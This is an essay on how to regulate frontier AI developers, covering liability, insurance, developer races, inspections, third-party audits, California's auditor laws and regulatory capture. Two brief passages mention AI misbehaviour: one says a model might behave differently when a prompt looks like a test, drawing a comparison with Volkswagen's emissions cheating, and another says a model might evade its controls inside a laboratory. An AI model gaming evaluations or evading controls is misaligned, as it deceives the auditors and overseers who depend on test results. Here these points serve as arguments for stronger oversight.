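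Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more than officials about their own models, which is a reason to prefer liability. Liability also costs little to run until harm occurs, while a regulator has to pay staff every year.

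When the harm could be very large, rules are probably better than liability, because the developer may be unable to pay for the damage or may escape a lawsuit. A person who falls ill in a deliberately caused epidemic may never learn that the people who started it used a particular AI model. Even if she does, the developer can argue that the criminals were responsible.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better for society, because regulators have imperfect information and liability doesn't make firms bear the whole cost of the harm they do. Rules could require the precautions that officials know about, and the prospect of lawsuits could give developers a reason to look for others. Ball's proposal, which offers developers protection from some lawsuits if they accept private oversight,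 would give up part of that benefit.

### Compulsory insurance and nuclear power

One possible remedy for the judgment-proof problem is to require firms to buy liability insurance, since they may not buy it voluntarily. Shavell's 1986 article describes someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. If he bought full cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses that he would not have to bear without insurance.

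*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines what happens when the law requires people to buy liability insurance. Suppose a person with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected payment is $1,000, since he can lose only the $100,000 he has. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so he has to take more of the possible harm into account when he decides whether to go ahead with the activity.

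Insurance also gives him more reason to be careful if the insurer can see his precautions. Reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point then lowers his premium by $500, whereas without insurance it would save him only $100. If the insurer can't see his precautions, he pays the same premium however careless he is, and the cover protects him from much of the loss, so compulsory insurance may make him less careful.

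In the 1986 article's nuclear example, an insurer can easily check whether a safety device is in place but may not be able to tell how well the company trains its operators. Similarly, an AI insurer could confirm that a developer stores its model weights on protected computers more easily than it could judge whether the developer's tests for dangerous abilities were any good. The insurer would also have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

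The law can instead require a minimum level of assets. This keeps out the firms with the least to lose without weakening the incentives of those that remain. But it also excludes some poorer firms whose work would do more good than harm. Shavell therefore finds that the best minimum is lower than the full possible harm. In AI, such a requirement would favour established developers.

Nuclear liability law combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the operators of large reactors buy as much cover as private insurers offer. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors must contribute to a common fund, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The insurance and the fund together provide more than $10 billion. If that is not enough, Congress decides what further help the victims get. International conventions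 from the 1960s make operators strictly liable and require them to have insurance, but generally allow a limit on what they owe.

The common fund protects victims from depending on the wealth of one company, and it gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' reactors. But because of the limit, an accident that did $100 billion of damage would cost the operators no more in compensation than one that did $20 billion. The limit recreates the judgment-proof problem for the worst accidents, and the United States relies on licences and inspections to prevent those. A similar fund for AI would have far fewer contributors, and a disaster involving one developer's model could reduce the value of the other developers just when they had to pay.

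### Races between developers

The €400 million saving counts only the price of the safeguard, but a developer in a race also saves time by leaving it out. If an earlier release earned the developer another €600 million, it would gain €1 billion in total, and a maximum fine of €600 million couldn't deter it even if punishment were certain.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, *m*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing. At 0, a team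 doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses this level of safety:

*safety = m ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1*

When *m* and enmity, *e*, are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5 instead, two teams choose complete safety. When two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

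The model assumes that there is a single race with one winner and that enough care removes all risk, so its percentages are not forecasts. It still gives a reason to be careful about what disclosure rules make public. Publishing how capable an unreleased AI model is could encourage rivals to hurry, while reporting this confidentially to a regulator would not.

Armstrong and colleagues don't include a regulator. A simpler example with two firms shows how a penalty can change the race. The figures are invented and represent each firm's profit.

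| | Firm B keeps the safeguard | Firm B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the safeguard** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 3, B earns 8 |
| **Firm A skips it** | A earns 8, B earns 3 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A earns more by skipping the safeguard, whatever B does. If B keeps it, A earns 8 instead of 6, and if B skips it, A earns 4 instead of 3. The same is true for B, so both skip it and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had kept it.

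Suppose that skipping the safeguard brings an expected penalty of 2.5. A firm that skips it then earns 5.5 if its rival keeps it and 1.5 if its rival skips it, so keeping it is the better choice in both cases. Any expected penalty above 2 has this effect. If the chance of punishment is 30 percent, the fine has to be more than 6.7, which is more than a careful firm's entire profit.

A penalty that is too low can produce an unfair result. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a firm earns more by skipping the safeguard if its rival keeps it (6.5 instead of 6), but more by keeping it if its rival skips it (3 instead of 2.5). One firm then skips it and earns 6.5, while the other keeps it and earns 3, which is less than the 4 it earned without the rule.

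The same thing happens if the penalty is high enough but applies only to A, perhaps because B is in another country or falls just below the law's compute threshold. B skips the safeguard and earns 8, and A earns 3. A then has good reason to want the rule extended to B or repealed, and the public still faces the danger from B's model.

If the rule binds both firms, each earns 6 instead of 4. A developer may therefore sincerely support a rule that costs it money if its rivals must obey it too. This is an exception to the earlier point that firms have reason to fight any rule that works. But a firm that expects to stay ahead by taking risks, or to escape detection more often than its rivals, would still prefer no rule.

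### Evidence from inspections and fines

Some of the best evidence on enforcement comes from workplace safety in California, where inspectors choose some firms in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not inspected. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injury rates fell 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, from about 2 to 18 percent for injury rates and from 8 to 51 percent for costs. The study found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

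The inspections were random, but the comparison was not a true randomised experiment. The US Department of Labor's review, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, explains that the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw, so they matched inspected firms with others from the same industries and regions. The review rates the causal evidence as "moderate". Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

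Inspections have not always worked so well. In a study described in Shimshack's review, Gray and Mendeloff found that the federal workplace safety agency's inspections reduced injuries by about 19 percent in 1979–85 and 11 percent in 1987–91, but by only 1 percent in 1992–98. Inspections that led to penalties reduced injuries significantly more than those that didn't.

Gray and Shimshack's (2011) review of mostly US research, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, found that enforcement reduces actual pollution, as well as later violations both at the firm it targets and at firms the authorities have not inspected or fined.

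One of the largest effects in Shimshack's earlier review comes from his study with Ward of 217 pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the statewide rate of water pollution violations by about two thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the reduction came from other mills, which had apparently concluded that the regulator was serious. The reduction shrank to about 27 percent in the second year. Official warnings without a fine had little effect.

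Larger penalties don't improve compliance proportionally. In another study that Shimshack describes, Stafford examined 8,411 hazardous waste producers after a 10- to 20-fold rise in maximum fines. The probability of a violation fell by only about 15 percent. If firms had followed Becker's condition closely and the chance of punishment had stayed the same, the increase should have changed the decision of any firm that wasn't already far from complying. Perhaps many managers didn't know the new maximum or didn't expect to pay it. In a survey of 233 firms, 89 percent of respondents could remember a penalty against another company and 63 percent had taken some action after hearing of one, but they often couldn't recall its size.

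Managers' attitudes, pressure from neighbours and knowledge of the rules also affect whether firms comply. Shimshack, in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, concludes that deterrence can't fully explain how firms behave. A developer may therefore keep a safeguard even when dropping it would save money, particularly if its staff would object.

These results suggest that regular inspections and credible fines would change what AI developers do, and that a visible case against one would influence the rest, since there are so few that all would hear of it. The mills' response declined after the first year, which suggests that regulators would have to keep bringing cases.

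The size of the improvement is a poorer guide to how well enforcement would prevent rare disasters. A 9 percent fall in injuries is worthwhile when thousands of people are hurt each year. But if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, a modest average improvement might leave most of the danger in place. Enforcement would have to change the behaviour of the least careful firm, but the studies mostly report averages.

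Counting accidents would not show whether an inspection programme had succeeded. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. On average, one would happen every 20 years. A programme as effective as California's would extend the interval to about 22 years, and nobody could detect that difference in time to improve the programme. Regulators would instead have to measure what developers do, such as whether they run the required tests, protect their model weights and report smaller incidents.

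A larger fine makes a developer more reluctant to break a rule, but if it has already broken one and nobody else knows, it also has more reason to keep quiet. This is a problem when the regulator relies on the developer's own figures. In a later study, Stafford found that serious hazardous waste violations fell in states that spent more on environmental protection, while record-keeping violations rose. Shimshack notes that pollution may really have fallen, but that some firms may also have stopped reporting their own violations.

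## How a regulator learns what a company is doing

To find breaches that a frontier developer does not disclose, officials need to know what its models can do, how well its safeguards work, what has gone wrong, and how it uses its models internally.

The developer holds most of the information a regulator needs. Outsiders can test a model after its release, and users will discover some of its faults. But they can't see an unreleased model, a failed safety test, or the records of what AI agents did on the company's own network. Developers have gaps in their knowledge too. Ball notes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. A duty to disclose helps when a company is hiding something, but if the company hasn't looked for a problem, somebody has to investigate.

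### Why companies' advice is a poor guide

The easiest way for a regulator to find out what a company knows is to ask it. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models the answers she would get when deciding whether to allow a new technology. The firms know how good their products would be, but she doesn't. One firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market. The others, the entrants, earn nothing unless she allows the technology. If she does, the firm with the best new product takes the whole market. Each firm recommends whatever would earn it the most and says nothing if it has no stake in the decision.

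An entrant that expects to win the new market recommends approval even if its product would do harm, since it has nothing to lose. The regulator therefore learns nothing about the danger from the entrant's support. The incumbent's advice is more useful because the incumbent could lose its present profits if the technology is approved. It never recommends a technology that would leave the public worse off, but it also opposes good ones if a rival would win the new market.

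When the incumbent is the only firm, the regulator can safely follow its advice. Each additional competitor makes the incumbent less likely to win the new market, and its advice less likely to be useful. In the simplest version of the model, all firms have the same chance of winning, so with five firms the incumbent wins one time in five. A regulator who rejects new technologies unless someone persuades her to approve them would then approve only one in five of those that would be improvements. If she approves them unless someone persuades her otherwise, she stops only one in five of the harmful ones. With ten firms, both figures fall to one in ten.

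Callander and Li give FM radio as an example of a good technology that an incumbent held back. In the 1930s the broadcaster RCA told the US communications regulator that FM would interfere with AM radio and the then-new medium of television. The regulator restricted FM, which took well over a decade to spread.

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) applies the result to AI developers, though the model doesn't fit them perfectly. In the model, harm comes from a poor product, so competition makes a harmful winner less likely. In AI, the most capable product may also be the most dangerous, in which case competition doesn't offer that protection. It is also hard to identify the incumbent when every large developer hopes to profit from the next release. If they all resemble the model's entrants, none of them is a reliable adviser.

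Callander and Li's model covers only recommendations that the regulator can't check. It excludes cases in which a firm can hand over hard evidence or a small experiment would reveal the harm. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask developers for test results, records and access to their AI models, and to give little weight to their opinion that a product is safe.

### Where the evidence can come from

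A regulator can combine several sources of evidence, each of which has its own weaknesses.

| Source | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Capabilities, safeguards and internal use | The company chooses the tests and the wording |
| Incident reports | Failures in real use | The legal definition is too narrow, or the company stays silent |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Few people know, and they risk their jobs |
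| Government testing | What one version of a model can do | Testers miss an ability, or the model behaves differently in use |
| Third-party audits | Whether the company's records support its claims | The auditor wants to keep the client |

California's SB 53 relies on company reports, incident reports and whistleblowers, whom it protects if they report serious risks. The legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state can't expect the industry to "grade its own homework". A company's reports can be truthful and still mislead, because the company can test for the dangers it expects to do well on, or stop testing when it gets a good result.

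The value of incident reports depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, European legislators wrote their definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that evaded its controls inside a laboratory but hurt nobody might not count, although regulators could learn a lot from such a near miss. To keep fear of punishment from discouraging reports, the United States lets pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which isn't the aviation regulator, and waives some penalties for those who do.

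Whistleblowers can expose what a company leaves out of its reports. But an employee has to recognise that something is wrong, and the people who know most about a model often own shares in the company. If their disclosure delays a release, they may lose money as well as their jobs. Officials also need enough technical knowledge to tell a serious warning from a disagreement between colleagues.

Government testers don't have to take anyone's word for a result, but they find only the abilities they can draw out of a model in the time they have. Their results also go out of date. Ball reports that developers change their models almost weekly, sometimes without announcing it, so customers may be using a different version from the one officials tested.

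### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on third-party audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run there with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report.

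In practice, factories could shop for a lenient auditor. Some paid as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, which changed four things:

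- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

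To see how well the old system worked, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories that were still using it. For particulate matter (soot and dust), only 7 percent of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, but 59 percent of the colleges' were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

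The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings at the same group of factories.

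Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings. When the researchers capped these, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they gave reasons to think the readings were genuine.

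The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay change had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Random checks, for example, do little if an auditor can still win business by being lenient.

AI auditors would be harder to check in this way. Two laboratories that sample the same waste water should get similar results, but two competent teams can disagree about how easily a criminal could get around a model's safeguards. A difference between two AI audits would therefore be weaker evidence of dishonesty. A second auditor could more easily repeat basic checks, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised and who had access to the model weights.

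### Boeing, credit ratings and Volkswagen

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing employees did some of this work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn of the change in time. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

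Delegation gave the regulator access to people who understood the aircraft, but Boeing still employed them. A congressional investigation found that 39 percent of those who answered a company survey in 2016 had felt undue pressure. An AI auditor working inside a developer's offices would also see a great deal, but would need an employer and a career independent of the developer. The MCAS case also suggests that a developer should have to tell its auditor about any important change after the first assessment. With models that change every week, the auditor would need continuing access to check that the developer was reporting these changes.

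Credit rating agencies are separate companies, but they have a similar conflict of interest because a bond's issuer usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

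Bad forecasts could explain much of this, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to bias. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's monitoring staff judged complex securities more accurately than its more business-oriented rating staff. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This is worrying for AI because an auditor might have only a few possible clients and lose much of its income if one left.

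In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment for ratings in advance. This makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee after a bad rating, but the client can still hire a different agency next time. A common fund that paid AI auditors and assigned them to developers would remove that threat.

Volkswagen's case shows how an honest tester can get a false result. The company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and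 admitted the deception only after American regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

A developer could similarly train a model to refuse the dangerous requests in a well-known test but still answer similar ones. A model might also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, even if nobody planned it. AI auditors therefore need some tests that the developer hasn't seen, and records from ordinary use to compare with the results. The power to refuse approval is also valuable, since regulators got Volkswagen to admit the truth by withholding approval it needed.

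### Rules that make firms write their own plans

A regulator that knows less than the company may not know which precautions the company should take, but it can require the company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this approach management-based regulation in 2003. A conventional rule might require a particular filter or limit how much pollution leaves a factory's chimney. Coglianese and Lazer argued that requiring a plan makes more sense when firms differ too much for one set of instructions and regulators can't easily measure the result. American food safety rules, for example, make meat processors identify the points where contamination could occur and decide how to prevent it.

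Frontier AI meets both conditions, and the safety frameworks that California and New York require are plans of this kind. Schuett and colleagues give another reason to use such plans. They assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices.

A company that writes its own plan has a reason to promise little. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken its plan, while one that promises three and runs all three has complied. An auditor who checked only compliance would give the better report to the developer that ran fewer tests. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum for every plan and rejecting plans that fall short.

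*Against AI Half Measures* (2025) raises a related objection to relying on audits and assessments, arguing that legal standards and enforceable limits on risk make companies accountable. The objection is strong when an auditor can check a company only against its own promises, but weaker when the law sets a limit and the audit provides evidence that the company has exceeded it.

### Regulatory markets

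In a regulatory market, private firms compete to do the regulating. The government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must buy regulatory services from one of them. Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* because they thought legislatures and agencies lacked the technical knowledge to turn public demands into workable requirements. Hadfield had ties to OpenAI, and Clark to Anthropic. In a later version (2026), they add that leaving technical standards to the industry lets private companies make choices about values that democratically accountable public bodies should make.

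Competition could encourage private regulators to develop better AI tests, but it could also encourage them to attract customers by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. The result depends largely on how the government pays them. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) compare two payment methods in a model where a private regulator can either invest in good testing or do almost nothing. AI companies see which it has chosen before deciding how careful to be.

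With a "bounty", the government pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. With a "vigilant" incentive, the government always pays, but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour that it should have found. The table shows the regulator's profit under each incentive, using Bova and colleagues' main figures. Good testing costs the regulator 1, the government pays 1.2, and a diligent regulator has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, while an idle one has no chance.

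| How AI companies behave | Bounty, diligent regulator | Bounty, idle regulator | Vigilant, diligent regulator | Vigilant, idle regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if the regulator is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never careful | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The top row matters most because it is where the regulator's effort changes what companies do. Under a bounty, a diligent regulator scares companies into being careful, so it catches nobody and loses money. It then stops investing in good tests, and the companies become careless again. The vigilant incentive makes diligence profitable if the payment exceeds the cost of good testing. But it doesn't help when companies would be careless whatever the regulator does, and when they are always careful, it pays an idle regulator more than a diligent one. In Bova and colleagues' simulations,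 the vigilant incentive therefore improves safety without making every regulator diligent.

The vigilant incentive resembles the second year in Gujarat, when auditors earned less if their readings didn't match those taken by the colleges. Both require someone else to find out what the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need a strong capacity of its own to monitor AI. Their simulations include 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which can learn by copying whoever does best. With only a few frontier developers and perhaps fewer auditors, there would be far less experience to learn from, and a catastrophe could happen before anyone had learned.

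Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a developer could choose not to join and go without the legal protection.

### Who would check California's AI auditors

California turned part of this idea into law on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, private auditors that the state recognises as qualified to assess AI systems. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow in 2025, as the source of the bill.

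Nobody has to use these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system as voluntary. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to get an audit to do business in the state, though an audit can help reduce their legal liability. Unless the state arranges something else, a developer that wants an audit would choose and pay the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat's old system.

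The licensing rules are stricter. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which organisations qualify. AB 1405 also requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The audit is tied to existing legal duties, so where the law requires a developer only to follow its own plan, a clean audit may be little evidence that the plan is good.

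The law bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who, within the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. It also bars auditors whose financial or other interests could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. These rules cover side jobs, shareholdings and recent employment, but they can't easily address an auditor's hope that the client will rehire it, because every auditor whom a client pays has that hope. Gujarat also had certificates, qualifications and a limit on repeat work, but its auditors still reported false results.

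Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. These records could help investigators after an accident, but the Gujarat results suggest that auditors become more honest when they expect someone to repeat their work soon. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a separate state commission to write audit standards. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the commission would also have developed procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the register. The power to remove auditors is useful only if the state can find out which audits were wrong.

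An auditor's independence matters more when certification gives a developer legal protection. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier design in which certification could have protected developers in civil cases. If a certificate can save a developer millions in court, the developer has more reason to choose a lenient auditor. A court can weaken this incentive by treating an audit as one piece of evidence about how careful the company was, and by ignoring the audit if the company withheld information.

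The Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed both bills, objected that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. Different standards could make companies pay for several overlapping audits. However, waiting for a common standard would leave regulators with the companies' own reports.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raises the possibility of placing staff from verification organisations inside frontier AI companies, where they could see internal use and unreleased models. Reports and tests of public products largely miss both. But as at Boeing, access would not protect these staff from pressure if the company could have them replaced.

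California could adapt the Gujarat system by charging developers a fee, putting the money into a common fund and assigning auditors itself. With five developers each audited twice a year, repeating a fifth of the audits would provide only two checks a year, too few to distinguish a careless auditor from an unlucky one. With so few audits, however, the state could afford to repeat part of every one. It would need its own testers or a second organisation that the developers neither chose nor paid.

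## How an industry comes to control its regulator

Good tests, independent auditors and heavy fines won't make companies safer if those companies can influence how the regulator uses these tools. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence leads to policy that goes against the public interest. The resulting rules can be too weak, or they can shut out rivals.

### Why five firms can defeat 300 million people

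Suppose a rule would bring five firms $200 million each and cost 300 million people $5 each. The firms would gain $1 billion and the public would lose $1.5 billion, so well-informed voters would reject it. But an hour spent reading about the rule would take time worth more than the $5 each person stands to lose, while each firm has good reason to hire lawyers, economists and lobbyists.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group often fails to pool its money. If a $50 million campaign could defeat the rule, it would cost each person 17 cents and save them $5. But a person who pays nothing also saves the $5 if enough others pay, and one contribution of 17 cents won't decide the outcome, so most people leave it to others.

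The firms face the same temptation, but they have much more at stake. One firm could pay for a $50 million campaign by itself and still come out ahead if the campaign raised the rule's chance of passing by more than 25 percentage points. With only five firms, it is also easy to see who hasn't contributed.

The public doesn't always lose. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on cleaning up toxic waste over the chemical industry's strong objections. Moss and Carpenter point out in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2014 book on capture, that the vote followed national news coverage of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State with chemical waste buried beneath it. Journalists had done the research for everybody, so voters no longer had to do it themselves. But this kind of coverage usually follows visible harm, so it is less useful against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

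### From buying protection to weakening rules

University of Chicago economist George Stigler studied electricity regulation with Claire Friedland and, according to ProMarket (2022), found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers. Stigler (1971) then argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Political parties need votes and money, and an industry can help with both. In return, it may want a subsidy, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or prices fixed by the government. Stigler thought an industry would often prefer limits on competitors to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it.

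One of his examples is the weight limits that American states had placed on trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Limits were higher in states where farms had more trucks, roads were better, and railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Good roads are a public-interest reason for a higher limit, but the other two patterns suggest that farmers and railways influenced the rules.

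Stigler's evidence on professional licences was weaker. He expected larger professions and those concentrated in cities to obtain licensing laws sooner. But more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he acknowledged that the results were not robust.

Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, argued in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) that a politician who wants to stay in office won't give an industry everything it asks for. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and customers would buy 20 million units at that price and a million fewer for every dollar added. The industry earns its highest profit, $100 million, at a price of $20. Cutting the price to $19 costs the industry only $1 million but saves its existing customers $10 million. A politician who makes that cut loses little support from the industry and gains a lot from customers. He keeps cutting until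 another dollar off would lose him as much support as it gained, which leaves the price somewhere between $10 and $20.

Capture is therefore a matter of degree in Peltzman's model, and the industry gets less when voters pay attention. Mining provides some evidence for this. Moss and Carpenter describe a study by Gordon and Hafer, who found that American mine safety regulators became more aggressive after highly publicised disasters.

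Stigler was mainly interested in agencies that controlled prices and competition within a single industry. Much of today's regulation instead protects health, safety or the environment across many industries, and companies mostly want less of it. Moss and Carpenter call the weakening of such rules "corrosive capture" and think it is probably much more common now than attempts to expand regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 policy experts. Most of them worried that AI regulation would be weakened in this way, though most did not think the industry had already captured American policy.

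The older view still has supporters. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a new technology tend to entrench the leading companies, and would rather let courts apply general laws on harm, fraud and contracts.

A rule can hurt small firms even if large firms didn't ask for it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Peltzman's later view that large companies could more easily afford to comply with drug approval requirements and the bank safety rules of 2010, and that the bank rules led many small banks to close. Such rules may still do more good than harm. Knowing who gained and who lost from a rule isn't enough to show that an industry has captured its regulator.

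### Moral campaigners and their commercial allies

An industry may also get the rule it wants because other people campaign for it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described this in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. The title refers to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for religious reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban, so the bootleggers didn't have to defend it in public.

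After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to remove a set share of the sulphur from their emissions, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to stop power companies from switching to low-sulphur coal from the West. A simple limit on emissions would have let each company choose the cheapest way to comply, but it would not have protected the eastern producers.

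This kind of alliance doesn't make a rule bad. Sunday closing may have been good for the public even though bootleggers profited from it. The details of a rule are better evidence of its merits than the list of its supporters. Suppose safety campaigners and a leading AI developer both want a law requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft. A standard that any competent company could meet would serve the campaigners' purpose. If the bill accepted only a security system that the developer had patented, that clause would mainly protect the developer from competition. The campaigners could ask for the clause to be removed without giving up anything they wanted.

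### How to prove capture

People often claim that an industry has captured a regulator, but they rarely prove it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the example of a letter that the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote in 1892. He advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, because it would probably come to share the railways' views. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it shows only how one lawyer expected the commission to behave.

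Carpenter and Moss object to Stigler's method of working out the purpose of a rule from its effects. Almost every rule makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They propose that a claim of capture should do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in a way that others can challenge.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest.
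3. Show that the industry intended this and took action that could plausibly have caused a significant part of the change.

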